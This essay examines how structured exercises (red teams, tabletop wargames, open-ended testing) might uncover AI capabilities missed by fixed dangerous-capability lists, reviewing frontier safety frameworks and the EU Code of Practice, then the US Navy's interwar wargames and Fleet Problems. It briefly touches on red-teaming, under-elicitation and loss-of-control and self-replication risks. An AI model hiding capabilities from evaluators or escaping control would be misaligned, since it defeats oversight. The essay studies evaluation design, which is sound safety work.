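# Using structured exercises to discover unanticipated uses of new AI capabilities

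## Why a fixed list of dangers can miss what a model makes possible

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them, usually before release, for abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe. These tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, are based on a short list of dangers that experts drew up beforehand, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The larger companies publish policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, that describe what they test for and what they will do if a model scores too high on the tests.

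A list like this covers only the dangers its makers thought of. People often find uses for a new technology that its inventors did not foresee. Armed forces faced this problem long before software companies did, and they have run exercises partly to be surprised early, when mistakes do little harm. Similar exercises now exist for AI. A red team looks for harmful uses or failures as an adversary would. In a wargame, people make decisions against opponents, and rules or umpires determine the results. In open-ended testing, testers look for unexpected abilities or behaviour in the model itself, without a fixed task list or pass mark. It is still unclear whether any of these methods reliably finds dangers that the lists leave out.

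### From a threat to a score

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the usual process, in which staff first identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm. From these they derive "critical capability levels", each the minimum set of capabilities a model would need for the harm to occur. They then write tests for those particular scenarios and set an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, to give warning before a model reaches it. When a model crosses the alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and plans a response.

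Meta's framework contains a worked example, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reprint. The outcome Meta wants to prevent is the fully automated takeover of a large company's computer network, one with up-to-date software and multi-factor log-ins. The threat scenario fills in the steps. The attacker's software gets into the network, finds sensitive data, copies it out, raises its own access rights and moves from machine to machine, and it does so very quickly or for much less than the same service costs on the black market. The capability that would enable all this, on Meta's account, is solving complex capture-the-flag challenges as reliably as a professional. (In a capture-the-flag challenge, the contestant breaks into a specially prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.)

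Suppose a test has forty such challenges (the numbers are invented). The tester gives the model a computer, some security tools and several attempts at each challenge, then counts how many it solves. The company has decided that solving thirty is professional level and that twenty-five should raise the alarm. The release can go ahead if the model solves twelve, but the company will look more closely if it solves twenty-seven.

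Every step after the first is based on the scenario. A score of twelve is therefore evidence about break-ins at well-defended companies, but it provides almost no evidence about dangers that Meta's staff did not write down at the start. A test with more challenges and a more careful threshold would have the same limitation.

A capability is something a model can do under at least one achievable set-up, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. The model that solved twelve challenges may therefore be able to solve thirty, if nobody gave it enough time or the right tools. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training. Much of that work goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Testers have under-elicited a model if they report it as less capable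 than it is because their set-up was too weak. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* rightly treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

A use is a purpose to which a person, an organisation or the model itself puts a capability. The same skill at finding software flaws can help someone break into a system or secure it.

"Unanticipated", finally, means absent from the written list of risks, scenarios and tests that existed before the exercise began. The list must be written because people tend to believe, once something has happened, that they saw it coming, and a dated document shows whether they did. Often no such document exists. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

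### Three ways to be surprised

The simplest kind of surprise is a listed ability that turns out stronger than expected. Evaluators might agree that hacking matters and write a test for it, but the forecast or the test itself could be inaccurate. For example, a model might solve twelve hacking challenges with one scaffold and, a month after release, thirty with another. Evaluators can mostly address this within the existing test, by trying harder to elicit the ability and by testing more often.

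A known ability put to an unlisted use is harder to catch, because the test score can be accurate without revealing that use. Suppose a model is good at finding gaps in computer code, and a firm uses it to find gaps in tax law or in the rules of a public benefit scheme, then exploits thousands of them in a week. The model has not changed since its capture-the-flag test. The evaluation lacked someone who knows how benefit schemes fail, and no amount of elicitation can make up for that.

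Google DeepMind's list is a milder, real example. In September 2025, sixteen months after the first version of the framework, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour at severe cost. By then, language models were already known to write persuasive prose, and many people outside the company had worried about it. The company's list had therefore left out a use that people could already foresee, which is different from missing one that nobody could have foreseen.

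Some abilities are not covered by any test, even when the danger is on the list. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, the company's evaluations for this threshold cover only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess, so they could miss a model that had become unexpectedly good at robotics. Other abilities might appear in neither the list of risks nor the tests. Suppose a model could identify the author of almost any anonymous document from a few paragraphs. That ability could expose whistleblowers, but cybersecurity tests such as capture-the-flag challenges would not reveal it.

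### The list that nobody can write

Making the list longer does not solve this problem. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known explanation in "The Role of War Games and Exercises", a chapter of a 1987 book on the management of nuclear forces (the blog Conversable Economist reprints the passage). However rigorous the analysis, he wrote, a person cannot draw up "a list of the things that would never occur to him". Schelling thought this was why a game could offer insights that analysis could not. He granted that games also hold people's attention and let players try out policies they would not yet want to propose in earnest, but he did not think these advantages alone put a game's insights beyond the reach of ordinary analysis, at least in principle.

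It is almost trivially true that people cannot list the things they would never think of, because they would have to think of an item to write it down. The same is true of a committee that works only with its own members' ideas. The missing items have to come from another person or from an unplanned event, such as an accident or an odd test result. An opponent in a game is one such source, because the player has to face moves they did not think of.

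A game may also fail to reveal uses that a fixed list misses. The opponent may have read the same briefing and picked up the same blind spots, and experiments on framing are directly relevant to this risk. An umpire may disallow an unusual move, or the game may produce a new idea that is worthless.

Schelling also claimed more than his impossibility theorem supports. He wrote that games can produce insights that "analysis, reflection, and discussion" cannot. The theorem may support this for analysis and reflection by one person alone, but in a discussion someone else may mention what never occurred to the first person. If games are better than discussion at this, the reason must be the properties Schelling had just set aside, namely that players who want to win try harder and that people will attempt in play what they would not propose in a meeting. That may well be true, but it is an empirical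 claim that the theorem does not establish.

Some dangers are missing from a list because people thought of them and left them off, which is a different kind of gap from Schelling's. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk: it should be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm should be sudden or beyond repair. These criteria exclude a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure, even if many people have thought of it. Cohere, a smaller developer, leaves out models that act on their own or copy themselves because it considers research into the likelihood of such abilities still immature. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since research on a danger tends to stay immature for as long as developers decline to test for it. A wargame won't fix omissions like these, which require different criteria for inclusion.

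### What rules and companies require now

European rules call for some open-ended testing, but less than they first appear to. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary document companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, according to the timetable in Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

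An appendix, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, names four "specified" risks that every company signing up to the safety chapter must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

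The European list is less fixed than its four headings suggest, because they are only a minimum. Signatories must also compile their own list, working from five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must take account of incidents, near misses and what they learn from monitoring a model after release.

Measure 3.2 of the Code then requires that evaluations include open-ended testing, "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This testing is part of analysing a risk that the company has already identified, and its purpose is to understand that risk better. A team working on cyber offence should therefore try things beyond its set challenges, and it may well find a stronger ability than it expected or an unlisted use of hacking skills. But the measure does not require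 anyone to look for dangers outside the company's list of risks. If a tester finds one anyway, the company can add it to the list at the next round. The Code sets general standards for evaluation teams (it suggests at least twenty working days for most evaluations), but it has no standard for how much open-ended testing is enough.

The companies' own frameworks offered even less at the end of 2025. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, each from 0 to 100%. For identifying unknown risks, every company scored between 0 and 10%, which was low even compared with the overall scores, which had a median of 18% and a maximum of 34%. Amazon and the technology company G42 hint that red-teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA writes that it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the twelve frameworks described a process explicitly meant to find a category of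 danger that nobody had yet identified.

These scores are weak evidence of what happens inside the companies. Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, so a company that runs free-form red-teaming every week but never mentions it in its framework would score zero. They also graded against a standard whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is one of those colleagues. The scores are much better evidence of what an outsider could hold a company to, and they suggest that in late 2025 this was close to nothing.

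Some of the documents have changed since. Google DeepMind's April 2026 version describes risk identification at greater length, and the company promises to "continue to assess whether there are other risk domains" that could bring severe harm. It gives no method for doing so, which was the main point of the original complaint. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside an older policy that remains in force. The new framework covers the four European headings and derives its tests from threat scenarios. It includes human red-teamers to check whether a model has crossed a threshold, but has no clause on open-ended testing. The document is only a public summary of OpenAI's framework for EU purposes, so the omission proves little.

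In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic writes that it cannot give much advance detail on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It proposes instead that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, using whatever evidence is suitable. The tests can therefore vary, but the policy keeps a list of thresholds.

A commitment to look beyond a fixed list of dangers would not be hard to draft. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, has published sample framework text that includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours. But it is hard to decide what a company must do to honour such a commitment.

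### What a fixed list is good for

Fixed lists are still worth keeping because testers can repeat a fixed test a month later, or give it to an outsider, and expect much the same result. The Code requires this kind of reproducibility for an evaluation to count as rigorous. Two red teams exploring the same model freely will find different things, and if the second team finds less, it is hard to tell whether the model was safer or the team was less skilled.

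Fixed tests also let a company compare one model with the next, because each model does the same tasks. Under the Code, a company may do less work on a model that is "similarly safe" to an earlier one. To argue that the two are similar, the company shows, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on the same benchmarks. Google DeepMind may also use light versions of its tests to help decide whether a revised model needs a full assessment.

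Most important, a list can tie a test result to a decision. For each of the four specified risks, a signatory to the Code must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. A company cannot define tiers for a danger it has not identified. If an open-ended test reveals an unexpected danger a few weeks before a planned release, there is no threshold for it and no agreed view of how serious it is, and with the release so close the company will be strongly tempted to decide that it is minor.

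A threshold affects a company's decisions only while the company keeps to it. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came near certain red lines. The same lack of resolve would also undermine open-ended testing.

So the two kinds of work are better seen as stages. Open-ended search finds possible dangers, and any that survive checking become scenarios with their own tasks, score and threshold. Harmful manipulation developed in roughly this way at Google DeepMind, although Flynn and colleagues credit earlier research on how AI systems manipulate people and don't mention an exercise.

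An easier way to discover unanticipated uses is to release the model and watch what people do with it. OpenAI argues for something like this in the case of manipulation, where it holds that many of the risks are better handled by monitoring after release than by tests before it. Millions of users will certainly try more things than any red team. This approach seems reasonable for harms that a company can notice and reverse. It is a bad approach for an engineered pathogen, or for a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are already on other people's computers. Stelling and colleagues make the general point that irreversible harms remove the feedback by which older industries learned from their accidents.

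### Four kinds of exercise

People run an exercise to discover surprising uses earlier, and on a smaller scale, than they otherwise would. The most useful question about any design is whether it includes a working model. Without one, players use a surrogate, such as a card describing what the model can supposedly do. They may think of a use nobody had listed, but they cannot show that any model is capable of it. With a working model, people can find out what it does, provided someone gives it the occasion to do it and someone notices.

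| Exercise | What happens | Working model present? | Surprise it could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human red team | People try to misuse the model or make it fail | Yes | A stronger ability than expected; an unlisted use, if the team knows the field; an untested ability, if the brief lets the team wander |
| Tabletop game | Players decide how to use or counter an assumed ability, and an umpire rules on the results | Usually not | An unlisted use; no evidence that a model has the ability |
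| Live trial | People or AI agents work with the model in a realistic setting while observers keep records | Yes | Any of the three, including uses to which the model itself puts an ability |
| Machine-run search | An AI system invents tasks, tries them on the model and scores the results | Yes | A stronger or an untested ability; an unlisted use only if the scoring can recognise one |

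## What the US Navy's exercises between the wars found and missed

After the First World War, most naval officers thought of aircraft as helpers for battleships, reporting enemy positions beyond the horizon and telling gunners where their shells were landing. By 1944 the US Navy had reorganised its Pacific fleet around aircraft carriers, which could sink ships and wreck bases far beyond the range of any gun. Between the wars, its officers played board games about a war with Japan at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, and took much of the fleet to sea for large exercises called Fleet Problems. People who argue for wargames today often cite this period as a model.

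The exercises deserve some of that reputation, but several of their best-known results concerned uses of aircraft the Navy had already planned. The less expected findings came from a fuel shortage and from an officer who kept counting after a battle was over.

### From the college to the fleet and back

In a game at Newport, students played both sides, often Blue for the United States and Orange for Japan. Each side first wrote an "estimate of the situation", which set out what the enemy might do and how to respond. The players then wrote orders and moved their fleets across a chart, while umpires worked out the results from a rulebook. The 1923 edition of the rulebook ran to 110 pages and covered gunfire, torpedoes, mines, submarines and aircraft. Calculating the results of three minutes of battle could take up to 57 minutes, according to Jon Scott Logel, a professor at the college who spoke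 in the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026). Students played small games throughout the year, leading up to a large one based on the Navy's actual plan for war with Japan.

In twenty-one Fleet Problems between 1923 and 1940, the Navy explored similar questions with real ships. Commanders received a mission and had considerable freedom in how to carry it out, and umpires ruled on the damage. Afterwards, senior officers criticised the operation in meetings and written reports. Captain Roncolato, in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, describes the arrangement as a triangle. The college passed the lessons of its games to the fleet, which used them to prepare the next Fleet Problem. The results went back to the college and to the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, who drew on them in deciding what to develop and buy. Many people moved between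 the three, and by 1939 more than nine in ten admirals had studied at the college.

Games and exercises had different weaknesses. The aircraft in the games were partly imaginary, because the rules allowed for improvements that the Naval War College expected within a few years. The naval historian Norman Friedman (2017) reports in *Winning a Future War* that many officers thought the games artificial or even rigged, because they could see how limited the real aircraft were. They had some reason for suspicion, since William Sims, the college's president after the war, used its games to argue that the naval treaty of 1922 was a bad deal for the United States. Friedman told the Hoover Institution that Sims had credited British guns with more power than they had.

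Exercises at sea used real aircraft, but they cost so much that everyone had to get a chance to fight. War games played without real ships could go long periods without a battle. In one game of the mid-1930s, the American fleet slipped away to the north and the commander of the Japanese side spent weeks looking for it, which was a useful lesson about the size of the Pacific. An admiral who arranged the same thing at sea would have had to justify spending so much on fuel for an exercise with no fighting.

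### One aeroplane for an air group

The first Fleet Problem, in February 1923, set an attacking fleet called Black against the defenders of the Panama Canal. Black had no aircraft carriers. The Navy's only one, *Langley*, was still being used that week to test how to handle aircraft on deck, as HistoryCentral's *United States Naval Aviation* records. The organisers therefore declared two battleships, *New York* and *Oklahoma*, to be carriers.

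*Oklahoma* catapulted a seaplane to scout ahead. Early the next morning a single aircraft, standing in for an air group, took off from small islands, flew over the canal's Gatun Spillway and dropped ten miniature bombs. Nobody fired at it or sent up a fighter, and in theory the bombs destroyed the spillway.

This use of aircraft was the designers' idea. They set up the exercise to test the canal's defences against air attack, and they invented two ships for the purpose. The exercise showed that a real aircraft could reach a real target without anyone stopping it. But one aeroplane is much harder to notice than the dozens it represented, and it doesn't have to wait for others to take off. The official report nevertheless called for stronger air defences and the rapid completion of proper carriers. According to MacDonald's *Flattops in the War Games*, attackers again sent one aircraft to represent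 each strike on the canal four years later, and by then this did not count as an effective test.

The Navy had some reason to think of aircraft as scouts, because its seaplanes, launched from battleship catapults, could do little except look for the enemy. To find other uses for aircraft, the exercise designers had to pretend that the fleet had a ship it had not yet built.

### Reeves and the experimental carrier

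*Langley*, a converted coal ship, joined the Fleet Problems in March 1925, and its crew earned an official "well done" for launching ten aircraft in thirteen minutes. Ten was a respectable number for scouting but a small one for a battle. Friedman argues that the college's games had exposed the problem, which was roughly how to get more aircraft into action from one ship, and that Joseph Reeves, a captain who had studied at Newport, went on to solve it.

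Reeves had qualified as an air observer, not a pilot, and only after he became a captain. When he commanded *Langley*, he changed how the crew arranged aircraft on the deck and had them launch and land planes much faster. Some longer-serving aviators thought this dangerous. Reeves showed that it could work, and his methods became the basis of all American carrier flying, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*. Friedman traces the effect as far as the Battle of Midway in 1942, where three American carriers operated as many aircraft as four Japanese ones.

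This case best shows why the Navy needed both methods. A board game can show that numbers matter, but it cannot show whether a deck crew can move aircraft quickly without killing someone. Officers who see a carrier as a place to keep a few scouts have little reason to find out. Reeves took a problem that the games had raised and, through deliberate work rather than by accident, found an answer that no designer had specified. He could work freely because the Navy treated his ship as an experiment and he had the authority to overrule the specialists.

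### The carrier that left the battleships behind

By January 1929 the Navy had two huge new carriers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and each side had one in Fleet Problem IX. Blue, with *Lexington*, had to defend the Pacific end of the Panama Canal. Black, under Admiral William Pratt, had to put the canal out of action. Pratt planned to take *Saratoga* south towards the Galápagos Islands with his battleships and destroyers, then turn north and approach from an unexpected direction.

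The exercise budget did not include enough fuel for all the destroyers to go that way. Reeves, now a rear admiral in charge of Black's aircraft, proposed sending only *Saratoga* and one cruiser, *Omaha*, and making the final approach at high speed. Pratt agreed. Before dawn on 26 January the carrier came within 140 miles of the canal and began launching 70 aircraft. They reached two sets of locks at about seven o'clock and surprised the defenders completely. The umpires ruled both sets destroyed. Black lost no aircraft to enemy action, although several ran low on fuel and had to land and surrender.

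The fuel shortage appears in the Naval History and Heritage Command account, but MacDonald, writing in 1962, describes the detour simply as a daring plan. If the newer account is right, an accident separated the carrier from the battleships, a player saw how to exploit the accident, and his commander let him try. The designers provided two real carriers and left the players free to use them as they liked.

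Much more of this was anticipated than the story suggests. Aircraft had been bombing the canal in exercises since 1923. Pratt had planned air strikes on the locks before anyone ran short of fuel, and Blue's commander, Vice Admiral Montgomery Taylor, expected them. Taylor spread out his cruisers and destroyers to find Black's ships at least two days before they came within range.

The new element was a carrier that left the battleships and fought as a separate force. The familiar category had obscured this use, because officers who thought of the carrier as support for the battleships had good reason to keep it near them.

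After the launch, Blue battleships found *Saratoga* in patchy fog and "sank" it. A submarine and then aircraft from *Lexington* each "sank" it again, but the umpires let it carry on. *Lexington* itself should have been out of the exercise, because Black's battleships had caught it at close range the day before. The umpires had ruled it only damaged and limited its speed to 18 knots, since Blue could have done little in the rest of the exercise without it. A Blue cruiser that *Saratoga* had "sunk" changed sides to replace *Omaha*, which was short of fuel. It then broke the rules by continuing to report *Saratoga*'s movements to its old commander.

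These rulings did not create the main result, because the 70 aircraft had left before *Saratoga*'s first sinking, but they did make the losses look smaller. Under strict rules, each side would have lost its only large carrier within about a day. Admiral Henry Wiley, who commanded the whole fleet, devoted half his report to aviation and worried about the danger officers had put the carriers in. Pratt thought that such a decisive strike justified risking, and even losing, the ship. The exercise could not settle their disagreement, because the answer depended on how many carriers the Navy could spare in a real war.

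The 1929 exercise revealed a new use for carriers, but after eight years of argument the Navy had not decided whether to adopt it. MacDonald's *Last of the Fleet Problems* records that after another Fleet Problem in 1930, officers recommended semi-permanent groups of one carrier with its own cruisers and destroyers. In the 1937 exercise, one commander still kept his carriers with the main fleet. His air commander objected that the enemy was certain to destroy a carrier tied to a slow formation.

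### The raid on Pearl Harbor in 1932

At dawn on Sunday 7 February 1932, aircraft from *Lexington* and *Saratoga* attacked the Hawaiian island of Oahu. Station HYPO's *The First Attack Pearl Harbor February 7 1932* (2017) gives a popular version of what followed. In this version, the umpires declared the attack a complete success, but reversed their decision under pressure from the War Department after senior officers complained that nobody could bomb anchored battleships so precisely.

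The raid in the 1932 exercise differed from the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor in its targets and in what the defenders knew. Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell, who led the raid, signed the U.S. Navy's *Operations of the BLUE Air Force in Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* (1932) less than three weeks later. It lists the targets squadron by squadron: hangars, parked aircraft, anti-aircraft guns, barracks and supply depots. It lists no battleships, and the defenders had none to attack. American Heritage's *Early Warning* (2026) says the defenders had battleships and cruisers to match the attackers', but Time's *Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* (1932) counted 17 submarines, a few minelayers and minesweepers, and 45 aircraft. The scenario was the recapture of Hawaii from an enemy who already held it. The defenders therefore knew that they were at war and that an attack was coming, which nobody at Pearl Harbor knew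 on the morning of 7 December 1941.

Yarnell's raid used about 150 aircraft, launched from some forty miles offshore in rough weather, and all of them returned. Some pilots wasted their ammunition on dummy planes, and one squadron bombed an ammunition depot that the defenders had already emptied. The umpires ruled harshly against the attackers over the next few days. By the evening of 10 February they had declared *Saratoga*'s flight deck out of action and left Yarnell with 52 of his roughly 170 aircraft.

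In his report he complained that umpires' rules "often react in artificial, misleading, or unforeseen ways", and he estimated that in a real war he would have controlled the air. But he admitted that a peacetime exercise does not demonstrate damage to targets, so his own estimate was also opinion. He mentioned no favourable verdict that the umpires later withdrew. There may still have been one, but an admiral with so many complaints about the umpires would have had good reason to mention it. War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, also describes heavy penalties on the attackers and no reversal.

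Yarnell had just led a carrier raid on Oahu in the exercise, but according to the U.S. Navy report, he did not expect an enemy to do the same. He wrote that carriers' main job was to fight at sea, and that it was "hardly likely" that any nation would ever have enough of them to risk them against shore defences when it had other means. He thought an enemy would more probably set up airfields on the outlying islands and keep its carriers out of range.

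Yarnell himself decided on the raid, in a written estimate before he sailed, but testing an air attack on Oahu was already one of the exercise's stated aims. Officers knew such a raid was possible, but their old view of carriers kept them from seeing that an enemy might think it worth the risk.

Some of the lessons had an effect. Yarnell used the experience to argue for more carriers. The troops who landed on Oahu a few days after the raid came ashore in ordinary motor launches, and sailors herded the troops' mules through the surf. The Army concluded that it needed proper landing craft and control of the air, and its 1944 manual on landings reflects those concerns. The exercises did much less to improve the defence of Pearl Harbor. Aircraft from *Saratoga* raided the base again in an exercise in 1938, and another exercise in 1940 showed that the Army and Navy still needed to cooperate better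 in defending Hawaii. By December 1941 the Navy had repeatedly rehearsed air raids on the base, but the Japanese attack still took it by surprise.

### The fleet that won its battle and sank

Of the Navy's war games, the large one in 1933 had the clearest effect on policy, and its main finding came after the simulated battle. The war plan at the time would have sent the fleet straight across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines and defeat the Japanese navy. In the game, Blue, the US side, won its battle as usual. Captain Van Auken, who evaluated the games, then examined the condition of the winning ships.

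Most of the American battleships were damaged below the waterline and would float only while their pumps ran. The Japanese could return to their dockyards for repairs, but the Americans had no dry docks nearby, so their ships would eventually sink at anchor in the southern Philippines. Van Auken compared this game with those of the previous five years, and his report went to the Chief of Naval Operations. Friedman told the Hoover Institution that the Navy then gave up the direct voyage and adopted a step-by-step advance, which is how it fought the actual war. He adds in his book that the Marines prepared to seize islands because the new strategy needed them as bases.

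This is better evidence of discovery than the raids on Panama and Pearl Harbor. Nobody seems to have designed the game to test repair facilities, and no player had to think of a clever move. The finding depended on rules that kept track of underwater damage, and on someone who asked what would happen to the ships next. But the Navy could have learned part of it by asking the Army. In the game the Japanese took Manila before the fleet could arrive, and an Army officer commented that the Army had expected as much for years.

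### What nobody had played

The most famous endorsement of the games came from Chester Nimitz, who had studied at Newport and commanded the Pacific Fleet during the war. He said that so many people had played out the war with Japan there, in so many ways, that nothing in it came as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks near the end. The Hoover Institution traces the remark to a lecture at the college in 1960. Logel says that the familiar wording dates from 1962, when the college corresponded with the retired admiral about it. Breeze (2025), in *The Art of War(games)*, takes the remark to show that Nimitz "knew wargames helped win the war". The remark is evidence of what he believed, or at least of what he was willing to tell the college.

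The kamikaze campaign was a large exception. A U.S. Naval Institute article (1946) reported that American naval forces in the Pacific suffered almost twice as many casualties between February and September 1945 as in any comparable earlier period. It attributed the overwhelming majority of these losses to the kamikazes, and described the campaign as a calculated operation rather than the desperate act of a beaten enemy.

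The exercises had included several elements of the kamikaze attacks. The games showed that both sides would lose aircraft at a tremendous rate, and Friedman credits them with the Navy's decision to train pilots in large numbers. The college's descriptions of the Japanese included "fanatical bravery". Fleet Problem IX included a one-way attack, in which a single amphibious aircraft, representing 24 others, flew too far to return, bombed the Atlantic side of the canal, then landed and surrendered. But apparently nobody asked what a brave navy would do when it still had aircraft but few skilled pilots. The players on the Japanese side were Americans who, as Friedman told the Hoover Institution, "played as Americans".

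The games missed other things too, despite what Nimitz remembered. The college did not know how good Japanese torpedoes were, although its players expected torpedo attacks at night. Its rules left out lucky hits, so no ship in a game could blow up as the British battlecruiser *Hood* did in 1941. It never played a large submarine campaign against Japanese merchant shipping, though such a campaign became a major part of the real war. Friedman attributes this to the assumption that Britain and other powers would be neutral, so American submarines could not sink merchant ships on sight without risking an attack on a neutral ship.

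The historian Craig Felker goes further in *Testing American Sea Power*, a study of the exercises at sea. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's summary, he argues that the Navy concentrated so much on winning control of the sea in battle that it missed the strategic importance of submarines, underrated landings from the sea and neglected the supplies that a long war would need. Friedman, by contrast, credits the Newport games with preparing the way for those landings. The two are partly describing different things, since planners at Newport could accept a conclusion while the fleet kept practising for a battle.

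The Navy also went to war without knowing how to operate several carriers together, according to *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026). In the battles around Guadalcanal in 1942, carriers fought singly or in loose pairs, improvised their communications, and could not reliably direct their fighters. Two, *Wasp* and *Hornet*, sank. The Navy still had no definitive guidance on multi-carrier formations in the spring of 1943. During most of the Fleet Problems, it had too few carriers to practise operating them together, and the exercises usually divided them between the two sides.

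Nimitz may have meant only that events in the war felt familiar. After enough games, most events will resemble something from an earlier game. Logel prefers the more modest case for the college that Nimitz had made in a lecture at Newport five days before Pearl Harbor. He said its graduates had learned to think about problems in a similar way and could therefore carry out a general plan independently.

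### A reversed ruling before Midway

Japanese officers also played wargames, but Friedman suspects that these were mostly rehearsals, in which the players carried out their own plan and then asked whether anything could go wrong. The most notorious took place in the spring of 1942, before the attack on Midway. The naval officers Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya described it after the war in their book *Midway*. Okumiya, one of the umpires, threw dice for an attack by American bombers based on Midway and got nine hits on the Japanese carriers, enough to sink *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, presiding, cut the nine hits to three, which saved *Akagi*. *Kaga* still sank, but it was back in service for the next stage of the game. A month later American aircraft sank both ships at Midway, along with two other carriers.

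The bombers that flew from the island in the real battle did not hit a single carrier. Dive-bombers from American carriers did the damage, so Ugaki had not thrown away an accurate prediction when he overruled the dice. Nine hits may well have been too many, and his first correction was defensible. Okumiya, the umpire he had overruled, was also hardly a neutral witness.

Bringing *Kaga* back is harder to defend, but American umpires had done much the same for *Saratoga* in 1929. Wiley, however, wrote at length afterward about the danger to the carriers, so the US Navy had a record of the warning despite the umpires' ruling. The Japanese went to Midway with their plan largely unchanged.

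### How much the exercises caused

Friedman claims that war gaming at Newport made an "enormous, and perhaps decisive" contribution to the transformation of the US Navy. He starts by comparing the American, British and Japanese navies. All three had excellent officers and built carriers, but only the US Navy ended up with large air groups, a steady supply of pilots and carriers that could return to action quickly after a bomb hit.

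He ties these differences to particular games. Bombs kept knocking out flight decks in the games, so the Americans looked for decks that a crew could repair at sea. The Japanese did not, and *Shōkaku*, one of their two best carriers, missed Midway because of damage suffered a month before. John Lillard, in *Playing War*, also credits the games with a central role in preparing the Navy.

The comparison with other navies does not support so strong a conclusion. Japan built a powerful carrier striking force without Newport-style games, and Jones notes that it began the war with better carrier aircraft and more experienced pilots. So a navy did not need such games to discover what carriers could do. The games may have helped the Americans see what a long carrier war would use up, which is where the Japanese were weakest. Britain's case has another explanation, which is that the Royal Air Force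 controlled the aircraft on British carriers for most of the period. Friedman himself told the Hoover Institution that he had tried to compare American games with those of other navies and that it "didn't work terribly well".

StrategyPage's review of Friedman's book mentions other causes at home: Admiral Moffett's long tenure as head of naval aviation, Reeves's time in *Langley* and the technical education of American officers. *To Train the Fleet for War* (Nofi, 2010) focuses on the Fleet Problems themselves. StrategyPage's review of that book points out that the Navy could train to a very high standard because it was at peace, had few duties overseas and kept the same people for years. Peter Perla, who writes about wargame design, treats games, exercises and analysis as parts of one cycle, in which each makes up for what the others lack. The story of Reeves and *Langley* supports this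 view, which implies that it makes little sense to ask how much the games achieved alone.

The Navy's own behaviour counts against the strongest version of the claim. The college lost most of its influence after 1933, and in 1939 and 1940 officers advocated a building programme that favoured battleships over carriers. Friedman concedes both points but replies that by then nearly all the admirals had played the games. The Hoover Institution likewise attributes most of the college's influence to the officers it taught. This is plausible but very hard to test, because there was no comparable group of American admirals who had not played. The evidence is more direct for the change of war plan, where there is a game, a written report, a recipient and a decision. "Perhaps decisive" is therefore a fair description of gaming's role in changing the war plan, but too strong for its role in the rise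 of the carrier.

Hindsight affects all of these judgements. Writers return to the Panama raid and the Hawaii exercise because they resemble the war that followed. They seldom mention the Fleet Problems of 1935 and 1936, in which MacDonald found nothing of significance for carriers. They also tend to forget advice that led nowhere, such as the request in Yarnell's 1932 report for "flight deck cruisers", a cross between a cruiser and a carrier, which the Navy never built. Historians who looked only at the exercises that resembled the later war could not tell whether the Navy was far-sighted or had simply tried many things.

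A fairer test would list the suggestions that came out of a full set of games and exercises and count how many were both new and right. The Navy left unusually good material for this because its officers wrote down what they expected before they played. Friedman read all the surviving games of the college's senior course, not just the few that most earlier writers had relied on, but he was studying their influence and didn't measure how often they were right. The Hoover Institution has now put a large part of the college's games from 1885 to 1945 online, so someone could do this count.

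## How later military experiments separate discovery from proof

The Fleet Problems trained crews, tried out existing plans and occasionally produced something new, such as sending a carrier out without its battleships in 1929. Military analysts have since tried to separate these purposes, because an exercise free enough to produce a surprise is usually too loosely controlled to show that the surprise is real. In 2002 the US armed forces combined them again in a very expensive experiment called Millennium Challenge, and two decades later its participants still disagreed about what it had shown.

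### Three kinds of experiment

*Code of Best Practice for Experimentation* (Alberts and Hayes, 2002), a handbook for US defence organisations, divides military experiments into three kinds. One kind, the discovery experiment, puts something new into a setting where observers can see what people do with it. When satellite navigation was new, the Marine Corps reportedly gave it to one battalion, allowed the Marines a few days to decide how to use it, and then sent them through a standard exercise at Twentynine Palms in California. Because the Corps already knew how battalions normally performed there, observers could see how this one used the equipment and what difference it made.

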